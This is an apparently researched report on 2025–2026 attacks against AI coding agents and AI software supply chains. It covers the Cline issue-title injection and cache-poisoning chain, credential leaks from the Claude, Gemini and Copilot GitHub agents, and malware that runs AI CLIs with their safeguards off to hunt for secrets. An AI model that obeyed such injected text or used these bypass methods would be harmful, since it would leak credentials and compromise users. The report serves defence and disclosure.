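Other researchers wrote their own attacks. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) and *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested complete coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *IterInject* (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by revising the injected text after seeing the agent's response. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues invited the public to attack 13 models in a competition with cash prizes. The company Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code at Anthropic's request, and Willison quotes the results.

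| Test | Agent or model | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Standard indirect injections | 23.3% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Standard indirect injections | 16.7% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Poisoned configuration file, about 40 runs | 31.0% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Same | 25.0% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | Same | 17.1% |
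| *Beyond the Payload* | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Same | 5.6% |
| *IterInject* | Claude Code | Nine targets, text revised after feedback | 5 of 9 targets |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | 271,588 attempts in 41 scenarios, 15 of them coding | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Trajectory Labs | Claude Code in auto mode with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 720 attempts in 72 scenarios | 0% |

These rates cannot be ranked against each other, because the tests differ in what counts as an attempt and how much help the attacker gets. The software around the model and the wording of the user's request also affect the results. GPT-5.4 did worse in Codex than in OpenCode on the same task. When *Beyond the Payload* replaced the ordinary request to set up a project with a terse one, the rate for Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 31.0 to 17.5 per cent. Its rate was 51.3 per cent on another task, where the injected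 instructions were in a test file. A vague request full of typing errors raised Claude Code's rate from 5.6 to 14.3 per cent, but there were so few runs that the difference amounts to about three attacks.

An agent can also resist attacks by doing less work. In *AutoRedClaw*, Claude Code was harder to attack than Codex, but it completed the user's task in 36.7 per cent of cases, compared with 70.0 per cent for Codex.

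Tests that use fixed attack texts underestimate what a persistent attacker can do. In *IterInject*, an undisguised instruction and an unrevised disguised one each fully succeeded on one of nine targets. Revising the attack after feedback, combined with the paper's other techniques, raised this to five. The attacks fully succeeded on all three targets that involved leaking information and on two of the three that involved a temporary action, such as running a command. They only partly succeeded on the three that required a lasting change to files.

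The competition's success rates are low partly because of how it was scored. In nearly all scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed it from the user, and they divided successes by all attempts, including exploratory ones. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of the attacks they submitted for judging. However, participants could see the conversation before writing their text, an advantage few real attackers would have. The rates cover agents that use office tools and graphical screens as well as coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

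Trajectory Labs' result is the strongest evidence that newer models resist injected instructions much better. If the 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4 per cent would be unlikely. But they shared 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about kinds of attack the testers did not include. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested that an attacker could publish a package with routine-looking test instructions that tell the agent to run a second, malicious package first. Later that August, Rehberger reported getting harmful code past auto mode with Opus 5 in 80 per cent of attempts, using a booby-trapped file that ran without the model having to obey any malicious instruction.

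## December 2025 to April 2026: how a GitHub issue title led to a tampered release

An attack on a coding agent usually puts one developer's machine and accounts at risk. An agent in a build pipeline may work close to the tokens used to publish the software, so an attack on it can reach everyone who installs that software. This is the fifth step of escalation. Many projects now run agents in their pipelines to sort new issues and review proposed changes. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made agent for such work. About 3,800 more refer to the equivalents from OpenAI and Google.

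### PromptPwnd: strangers' text beside dangerous permissions

In *PromptPwnd*, published on 4 December 2025, Rein Daelman of the security company Aikido reported finding workflows that put text from issues, pull requests or commit messages into a model's prompt. These workflows also gave the model access to valuable credentials and to tools that could run commands or change the project. Some started only for people who already had rights in the project, but others started whenever anyone filed an issue, so an attacker needed only a GitHub account.

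One of the affected projects was Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. Its issue-sorting workflow held keys for Gemini and Google Cloud and a GitHub token. The agent could run just four commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on an issue. Daelman wrote an issue about a broken login button and added instructions to copy the credentials into the issue's text. The agent copied them, and on a public project anyone could then have read them.

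The developers had passed the issue's text to the workflow as a variable, a standard precaution against command injection that stops the command line from running the text. But the model still received the text and could act on it. The short list of permitted commands didn't help either, because editing an issue, which was allowed, was enough to publish a secret.

Daelman ran these tests on a private copy of the project with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Aikido, which sells software for finding such flaws, said that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found. In *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the cloud security company Wiz also reports widespread mistakes of this kind, affecting projects with more than 200,000 GitHub stars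 (users' bookmarks) between them.

By default, only people who can change the project's code can start the Claude Code Action, but a maintainer can open it to everyone, a setting Daelman called "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start such a workflow could almost always make it leak a privileged GitHub token. This held even when the attacker's text was not in the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools.

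### An agent that anyone could start

On 21 December, seventeen days after Aikido's warning, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow that used this setting. The company of the same name distributes Cline as an extension for code editors and as a command-line program, the Cline CLI, and had recently celebrated five million installs. Whenever anyone opened an issue, the workflow started Claude to analyse it and reply. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, and Claude could run commands, write files and browse the web.

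In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding the flaw in late December and testing it on a copy of Cline's repository. He wrote an issue title that presented installing a helper package as a routine step before the sorting could begin. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, installed the package in every attempt. A package can run code while it installs, so the model had no chance to inspect that code first.

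An attacker who got this far would control a temporary machine with few permissions. The workflow could read Cline's source code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. The only secret the attacker could reach directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. The publish tokens were in another workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night at about 2 a.m. UTC.

### From a shared cache to the publish tokens

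GitHub Actions, the service that runs these workflows, lets a job save files, typically a program's dependencies, in a cache so that later jobs don't have to download them again. All workflows that run on a project's main branch share one cache, and they can read and write it even if their instructions never mention it. Cline's issue-sorting and nightly release workflows both ran on the main branch. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting workflow could therefore leave altered files in the cache for the release workflow, a technique called cache poisoning.

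An attacker couldn't replace the cached dependencies directly, because GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry and the issue-sorting workflow lacked permission to delete one. However, GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. It used to do this once every 24 hours, but since 20 November 2025 it has done so immediately. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine dependencies, then save altered ones under the same names, all within minutes. Cacheract, a public tool that Khan had written for his earlier research, had automated the whole procedure since December.

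The nightly job looked up its dependencies by a name computed from the project's lock file, which lists the exact packages required. The name reflected what the entry should contain but did not verify the files in it. The job would therefore load the altered files and run the attacker's code alongside three publish tokens, one for npm and one each for the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, two sites that distribute editor extensions.

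Cline had taken more care with its production releases. The workflow for them did not load the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. However, the nightly tokens could publish production releases too:

- The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX issue a token to a publisher, not for a single extension, and Cline used the same publisher identity for its nightly and production extensions.
- An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its CLI under the same package name.

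Anyone who copied a nightly token could therefore publish a production release from their own computer, without going through Cline's approval step.

### Forty-seven days from report to release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and to the chief executive on 18 January, and neither replied. He sent a last email on 7 February and received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that handled publishing credentials and began to replace those credentials.

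Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension sites, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff had checked a page for managing the organisation's npm tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked, and he told the company. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing token and found no unauthorised releases, and that users did not need to do anything.

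At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI (cline@2.3.0). The security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a user account published this version by hand, whereas earlier releases came from an automated workflow. Version 2.3.0 also lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the workflow that built it.

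Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. By then the tampered version had been available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. This is close to the package's normal traffic. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, reports 418,545 downloads for the preceding 30 days, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The number of people affected was probably lower, since build servers also download packages.

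### What the tampered version did

The only functional change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent unrelated to Cline. The Cline program was identical to the previous release. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The tampering did not affect Cline's editor extensions, which had far more users than the CLI.

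Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. OpenClaw can run commands and read files on its user's computer, and it normally has a background service that keeps running after a restart. Likhith argues that this service would give an attacker lasting access to the machine. But Plate found that the tampered release neither installed nor started the service, and judged that the attack had "more the character of a prank". Plate's finding is more relevant because Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once its service is running.

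The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the incident as low severity. Michael Bargury (2026) objects in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that a breach of this kind is "as high as it gets". The low rating fits the harm users suffered, but Bargury's objection concerns the access the attacker had gained. The security company SafeDep similarly notes in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that the same installation step could have delivered a program that steals passwords.

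### How the attacker got the token

No one disputes that someone outside Cline obtained and used the npm token, or that the issue-sorting agent was vulnerable. It is less certain that the token was stolen through that agent.

Before Khan published his findings on 9 February, he noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly releases from 31 January to 3 February. A clean-up step at the end of the job had failed without any output. That step rarely fails, but Cacheract can cause it to when the files it alters do not suit the machine running the job. Khan concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, possibly with Cacheract, his own tool. He called the issue-sorting workflow "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

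In its post-mortem, Cline describes what an attacker could have done through the workflow and states that a third party used the exposed token, but it doesn't say how that person got the token. The AI Incident Database is also cautious, using the phrase "reportedly exploited" in *Incident 1680*.

The most direct evidence comes from Bargury, who used an investigation tool built on Claude Code to search GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The search recovered a deleted issue, number 8904, which an unknown account had opened in Cline's real repository on 28 January. Its title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package and closely followed one of Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a copy of the repository that was public at the time, so someone watching his GitHub activity could have found the technique 12 days before he published it. Khan told Bargury that the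 account was not his, and has since said he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

The account closed the issue about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed further test issues until 31 January, the day the odd nightly failures began. Given this timing and the copied title, the attacker probably got in through the issue-sorting agent. But no published log shows Claude installing the package from issue 8904 or the token leaving the nightly job. The attacker had also deleted the scripts the package was meant to run, and Bargury could not recover them.

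### Research demonstration or attack

Bargury considers the evidence "consistent with a security research demonstration rather than a malicious campaign". The tampered version installed harmless software. The account that opened issue 8904 had tried a different technique the day before on a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for people who look for flaws in return for rewards. It had also used a service that security testers often use to confirm that an attack works. SafeDep also thinks the release looks like a proof of concept.

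The evidence does not establish who published the release or why. Bargury attributes it with high confidence to the person behind the account, but nobody has identified that person. They could also have passed the token to someone else. The harmless payload could also have been a prank.

Publishing version 2.3.0 was an attack on a real project, whatever the motive. Khan had tested his technique on a copy and reported it to Cline, but the person who published the release had no permission from the company and put software on users' computers without their consent. The record contains no sign of financial gain or stolen user data, so it does not support calling the incident a criminal campaign.

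### Seven failures and the change that mattered most

If the attack took the probable route, it depended on several separate mistakes. Plate inferred the last one in the table from the package's public data.

| Failure | Safer arrangement | Likely effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could start the agent | Start it only for people with write access | The stranger's issue would not have started Claude |
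| The agent could run commands and write files | Give it only the tools needed to read and sort issues | The attacker's package would not have run |
| The nightly release loaded a shared cache | Build releases without the cache | The attacker's code would not have reached the tokens |
| Nightly tokens could publish production releases | Use a separate publisher and package for nightly versions | Stolen tokens could have published only test versions |
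| Nobody acted on the January report | Monitor the security inbox | Cline could have closed the flaw before 28 January |
| Cline deleted the wrong npm token | Check that the exposed token no longer works | The release on 17 February would have failed |
| npm still accepted a long-lived token | Accept only short-lived credentials from the release workflow | The attacker could not have published from another computer |

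Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the release of 17 February as it happened, although some would have come too late to prevent a theft. Deleting the right npm token on 9 February would have made a stolen copy useless, but by then the attacker could have held all three tokens for more than a week. They could have used the other two to publish an altered version of the editor extension, which many developers set to update automatically.

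The best change would have been to give the agent no way to run commands. This would have stopped the attack at the first step, even if the model obeyed the title, and protected all three tokens. It would also have followed the rule of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Sorting issues does not require an unrestricted command line, so Cline would have lost little. Cline concluded that giving a model command-line access while it reads untrusted text is equivalent to giving that access to every GitHub user.

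Isbarov and colleagues later tested a similar restriction on agents that review pull requests. Without defences, all nine of their attacks succeeded. When they restricted the agents' tools, the credential thefts failed but five attacks still worked. Four distorted the agent's verdict on a proposed change, and the fifth increased the project's bill for the model. The restriction also blocked one of five legitimate tasks because that task needed the command line. The choice of permitted tools also matters, because the agent in Google's project leaked its keys by editing an issue.

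Removing the cache from the nightly release would have been the next best change. It would have stopped any compromised workflow, with or without an AI agent, from reaching the tokens this way, and would have added a few minutes to each build. But an attacker could still have taken over the issue-sorting machine and stolen the key to Cline's Anthropic account.

Cline has since made both changes. It removed the AI workflows and says any future ones will be read-only, with no access to the command line. It now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials, and when it replaces a credential, staff must test that the old one no longer works.

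### Comment and Control: one method, three vendors

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed in *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) that agents from three large vendors had the weakness Aikido had described. Guan first tested Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws, and then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, to test Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

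The name is a play on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct machines they have hijacked. In these tests, GitHub was the channel. The attacker's instructions arrived in an issue or pull request, and the agent wrote the credentials back to GitHub, so the attacker needed no server.

| Agent | Where the instructions were | Where the credentials appeared | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
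| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Review comment and workflow log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments below it | Public comment | $1,337 |
| Copilot agent | Hidden comment in an issue | File in a pull request | $500 |

The first two attacks started automatically when the attacker posted the text. The Copilot attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent, but the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request.

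Copilot also had three protections outside the model, and Guan got past all of them. GitHub removed secrets from the environment where Copilot ran commands, but other processes on the same machine still held them, and Copilot could read them there. A scanner checked outgoing changes for anything that looked like a credential but did not detect credentials that Copilot had encoded. A firewall blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub, where the attacker would collect the file.

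The vendors' first responses left much of the problem in place. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command Guan had used to read the secrets, but another command could do the same. Google added warnings to the agent's system prompt but left its tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub initially closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan supplied more evidence, GitHub reopened the report and said it was exploring further restrictions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that none of the three companies published a security advisory, so people who ran older versions might not have learned of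 the risk.

Newer models are harder to attack this way. Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories and put instructions in the text of pull requests and issues. None of the attacks they counted for this comparison succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they ran each attack only five times, and five failures are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 43 per cent. The failures are also weak evidence about how the models would handle differently worded attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all four attacks in this comparison, yet Claude Opus 4.5, from the same generation, had installed Khan's package every time.

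The same study found that the instructions were more effective in a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which coding agents load to get standing instructions from a project's owners. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request. If the workflow fetches the proposed files before the agent starts, the agent loads the outsider's file as if the owners had written it. In one test, a pull request added a flawed security module and a configuration file that told the reviewer to leave that type of code to another team. Claude reported the flaw only when the configuration file was absent. Both attacks of this kind succeeded against seven of the nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both.

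Isbarov and colleagues compared real workflows with three simulated test environments. Of the 14 attacks that worked in the real workflows, one simulation missed 10 and the other two missed all 14, largely because they did not reproduce details such as where GitHub's software stores a token during a job. The Cline attack depended on a similar detail, GitHub's rule for clearing a full cache.

Comment and Control was a demonstration, and Guan describes it as one. Guan published a test repository for the Claude attack and reported all three flaws through the vendors' bounty programmes. The Next Web writes that Guan "hijacked" the agents and stole keys, but neither it nor SecurityWeek names a project that lost credentials to an attacker. A project's exposure depends partly on what starts its agent. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork (an outsider's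 own copy of the project), so the Claude attack works only where maintainers have overridden this. The default does not cover workflows that start when someone files an issue or posts a comment, as in the Gemini attack and the Cline case. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub and found that people have also tried to steal secrets from real projects with hidden instructions.

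## 2025 and 2026: tampering with the packages, plug-ins and models that AI systems use

The tampered Cline release reached users through a registry they already trusted. An attacker can distribute tampered software this way without first manipulating an AI agent. AI applications contain libraries, connectors, extensions and sometimes whole models that their developers downloaded from someone else, and an attacker who alters one of these components can reach every application that includes it.

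| Tampered part | Case | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary packages | Trivy and LiteLLM, February and March 2026 | None; the attackers stole credentials from the software around it |
| Packages and extensions that carry a prompt | Amazon Q, July 2025; Nx, August 2025 | Intended as the attacker's tool on the victim's computer |
| Connector | postmark-mcp, September 2025 | None; it requested the right email and the connector copied it |
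| Skills | OpenClaw's marketplace, early 2026; laboratory tests | Manipulated in the tests; in the marketplace, people were the main target |
| Editor extension | Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, autumn 2026 | None reported |
| Weights and training data | Experiments, October 2026 and earlier | The model itself was altered |

### Trivy: a stolen token that kept working

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their build pipelines, where it can often reach the same secrets as the rest of the job. An attacker who controls Trivy can therefore steal credentials from projects that use it.

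One workflow in Trivy's own pipeline started whenever an outsider proposed a change, and it ran code from that change with access to the project's secrets. Security researchers call an attack on such a workflow a "pwn request". Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* reports that the company's automated scanner flagged this flaw on 29 November 2025.

At 00:18 UTC on 27 February 2026, an account named MegaGame10418 opened a pull request on Trivy, added malicious code within a minute and closed the request seconds later. The code searched the memory of the machine running the job for secrets and sent them to an outside address. The last data arrived nine minutes after the attacker added the code. The stolen data most likely included the token for aqua-bot, Aqua's automation account. At least 33 workflows relied on this token, according to Boost Security's *20 Days Later*, and the attacker's later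 actions showed that it allowed changes to several of Aqua's projects.

The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the replacement was incomplete, so the attacker still had access. Cline had made a similar mistake three weeks earlier.

On 19 March at 17:43 UTC the attacker used aqua-bot to start Trivy's release process with altered instructions. The process fetched extra source code from a web address that imitated Aqua's, built it into the program and published the result as version 0.69.4. The extra code never entered Trivy's repository, so a developer who read the source there would not have found it. Boost reported that Homebrew, a popular installer for Macs, had also distributed the malware, but later withdrew the claim. Homebrew had compiled its own copy from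 the clean source.

The attacker also altered two ready-made steps that other projects use to run Trivy on GitHub. A project usually refers to such a step by a version tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code and that anyone with enough access can move. The attacker moved at least 75 of the tags on the main step, leaving only one untouched, and copied the authors, dates and descriptions of the original changes to make the new ones look old. More than 10,000 GitHub workflows referred to this step. Their next scan fetched whatever the tag now pointed to, so their owners could receive the malware without installing or updating anything.

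The malware collected cloud keys, passwords, publish tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, then let the real scan run so the job appeared to finish normally. Version 0.69.4 was available for just over three hours, but the altered GitHub step remained in use until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attacker got in again, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

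The stolen data went into a file named after TeamPCP, a criminal group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems, and part of the malware was labelled "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua points out that an impostor could have added the name, but considers TeamPCP's involvement plausible because the tools resembled the group's earlier ones.

### Who ran hackerbot-claw

In the same days, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw was searching public projects for workflows it could exploit. StepSecurity dates this to between 21 February and 2 March. The targets included Trivy and projects belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Boost reports that the attacker ran it with OpenClaw, the agent that the tampered Cline release installed.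 Datadog treats the AI identity as the account's own claim. If the claim is true, the attacker used a model, but the flaws it looked for were ordinary mistakes in build pipelines.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a public tracker kept by Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz, names MegaGame10418 as the account that stole the token from Trivy and lists the claim that this bot did it as false. The timing also contradicts that claim, because MegaGame10418's pull request came about five hours before the bot's main campaign. Many reports still blamed the bot. The security company Aviatrix, for example, states that an autonomous AI agent stole the token.

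It is less clear whether one person ran both accounts. A Trivy maintainer who had studied the project's audit log thought this likely. On 28 February, aqua-bot created branches (parallel copies of the code) named with the same two emoji that hackerbot-claw used in its pull requests. Boost concluded from this that hackerbot-claw's operator was testing the stolen token. However, according to Aqua's official post-mortem, as quoted by ramimac, hackerbot-claw's software and behaviour differed from those in the other events. One person could have used different software for each account, or the thief could have shared the token or imitated hackerbot-claw. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and nobody has publicly identified hackerbot-claw's operator.

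MegaGame10418 had tried the same technique on a New Relic test repository on 27 January, the same day that the account behind the Cline issue tried an attack on a New Relic test project. Two other accounts also probed the repository that day, so the timing is weak evidence that the two accounts are connected.

### LiteLLM: one library with keys to many AI services

LiteLLM, from the company BerriAI, lets developers write requests to AI models in one format, which it translates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another provider. It needs an access key for each provider. A thief with those keys can run models at the owner's expense, and the machines that run LiteLLM often hold cloud and database passwords too.

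LiteLLM is also widely installed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports 3.4 million downloads in a single day and notes that software from basic scripts to advanced coding agents depends on it. A developer who installs an agent framework or an MCP server may therefore install LiteLLM without choosing to.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that one security-testing job in BerriAI's pipeline had access to more than 230 secrets, although the published list also includes ordinary settings such as web addresses. The secrets included keys for dozens of AI services, credentials for three large cloud providers, and the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python registry. The same job installed and ran Trivy.

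On 24 March, five days after the malicious Trivy release, someone uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI without going through BerriAI's release process. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 appeared 13 minutes later and ran its malware whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. Both versions gathered credentials and sent them to a domain that imitated the project's name.

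PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the publishing token leaked through the compromised Trivy, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the team believes so. But Boost checked the job's logs and found that every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed the previous, clean version of Trivy. BerriAI did not use the altered GitHub step either. If Trivy was the source, the malicious version probably ran somewhere else, such as on a developer's computer. The timing and the attackers' signatures make the connection likely, but no published log shows the token being stolen.

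A programming error exposed the attack. The malware in version 1.82.8 kept starting copies of itself until a machine at the company FutureSearch crashed. A researcher posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. An hour later the attacker, using a LiteLLM maintainer's hijacked account, closed the warning without comment. Of the 334 comments eventually posted under it, 293 were stock phrases of thanks that made the real discussion hard to find. They came from 123 accounts, most of them years old and apparently belonging to real developers, so Boost suspects that the attacker had stolen their login sessions. The attacker then made 70 private BerriAI repositories public in just over three minutes, including some whose names suggested a connection to customers' live systems.

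LiteLLM was valuable to the thieves because of the keys stored alongside it. No step in this chain involved a prompt or a model behaving incorrectly.

### How long the LiteLLM versions were available

LiteLLM's notice gives the exposure as about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and its *Security Townhall Updates* repeats the 40-minute figure. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* puts the quarantine at 13:38, which would make the exposure almost three hours.

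PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the download records. It received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so it could not have acted within 40 minutes. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 without specifying a version to check their systems.

People and build servers downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. The package normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. PyPI estimates from these figures that 40 to 50 per cent of installations during the attack were set to fetch the latest version rather than a fixed one. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the whole gateway, were not affected because its build specified an older version.

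### From stolen keys to further victims

PyPI describes the attack as a cycle in which malware in one package steals publishing tokens from developers who install it, and the attackers use those tokens to alter the next package. On 27 March they published malicious versions of telnyx, a library for telephone services, and these stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign passed through npm and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI. The later victims on ramimac's list include the AI company Mistral AI, the password manager Bitwarden and GitHub, which lost about 3,800 internal repositories.

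The thieves also used the credentials directly. According to Ramimac's summary of a Wiz investigation, the attackers tested stolen keys automatically and, within 24 hours, were listing the victims' cloud users, servers and stored files. In a case that Kudelski Security investigated, they searched all 29 Amazon cloud regions available to the victim and scanned storage that contained five unencrypted private keys.

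KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that in August 2026 Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, who they believe are members of TeamPCP. In a statement that ramimac reproduces, an FBI official called one of them the group's alleged leader and connected the arrests to the attacks of March 2026. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* reports that police estimate the campaign led to the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. The charges are allegations, but the case differs from most attacks on AI assistants, and from the harmless program in the Cline release, because it is a criminal investigation into large thefts from real companies.

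### Malware that gives orders to AI tools

Other attackers put a prompt inside the tampered software. In July 2025 someone got malicious code into Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, a coding assistant with nearly a million installations. They exploited a token in the project's build configuration that had more access than it needed. Amazon then released the change in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to start Amazon's command-line assistant with its approval checks turned off and prompt it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon replaced the release with version 1.85.0, and said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that they had made the code defective on purpose, as a warning.

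The attack on Nx the following month did work. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, with millions of downloads a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers used a stolen publish token to publish altered versions to npm. They had obtained the token through a GitHub workflow that inserted the title of a pull request into a command line, so the computer ran part of the title as a command. In the Cline case, a model had to follow instructions in the title for the attack to work.

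The altered packages collected passwords and tokens during installation. They also checked whether the developer had the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, the malware started the assistant with its permission checks disabled and asked it to list files likely to contain wallets, keys or other secrets. The malware then uploaded what it found to a public repository that it created in the victim's GitHub account.

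An assistant can guess from a description which files matter, whereas an ordinary program finds only the names and patterns its author thought of. The assistant is also a program that the developer runs every day. Using an assistant probably gave the attackers limited benefit, because the Nx malware already stole the most obvious credentials without one.

These attacks also bypass much of what model makers do against prompt injection. Training makes models less likely to follow instructions in web pages and documents, but this malware ran under the developer's account and submitted its request as the developer would, so the model received it as a user's instruction and not as outside text. The model could still refuse a request that looked harmful, but the approval step that might have alerted the developer was already off.

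The attackers who stole from Trivy apparently also used this method. Aviatrix reports that, after the February theft, versions 1.8.12 and 1.8.13 of Trivy's editor extension appeared on Open VSX with hidden prompts instructing AI coding assistants on the developer's machine to examine the system and try to send the results out through GitHub repositories.

### Connectors that betray a correct request

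An MCP server can carry an attack in its code, which the model never sees, as well as in the tool descriptions that the model reads. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported malicious code in postmark-mcp, an npm package that connected agents to the email-sending service Postmark. An outside developer had published the package, and Postmark said it had no connection with it. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

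Suppose an agent uses this server to send a customer a password-reset message. The model outputs a tool call with the right recipient and text. The server then adds the second recipient and reports that the message has been sent. A filter that examined the user's request, the tool's description and the model's output would find nothing wrong, because the theft happens after the model outputs the tool call.

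Because the 15 earlier versions were harmless, a company that inspected the package when first installing it would have approved it, and an automatic update would then have delivered the altered code.

### Malicious skills

A skill combines both routes, since it contains text for the model and often scripts for the computer. In February 2026 Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, and classed 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign. The skills posed as tools for tasks such as trading cryptocurrency, and their instructions included password-stealing software falsely presented as a requirement. The attackers mainly expected people to download the program or paste in a command, but an agent with permission to run commands could have done this for them.

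*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill could manipulate an agent without giving it a suspicious instruction. The method hides harmful code in the examples and configuration templates that skills normally contain. A coding agent tends to treat an example in the documentation as the correct way to do something, so it copies the example into its own program and runs it. Safety training mostly teaches models to recognise harmful requests, so it offers little protection against an attack that doesn't contain one.

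The harmful parts were disguised as routine functions. In one of the paper's examples, a skill for editing presentations includes an instruction for the agent to back up each document after a change. The backup script sends the document to the attacker and hides any errors.

The researchers used a model to generate 1,070 malicious skills in 15 categories of attack from 81 seed examples. They tested the skills on eight combinations of four agents (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI) and five models. Between 11.6 and 33.5 per cent of the skills got past both the model's safety training and the restrictions in the agent's software. Skills with explicit harmful instructions never succeeded against the best-defended combination. This fits Ye and colleagues' warning about low failure rates on familiar attacks.

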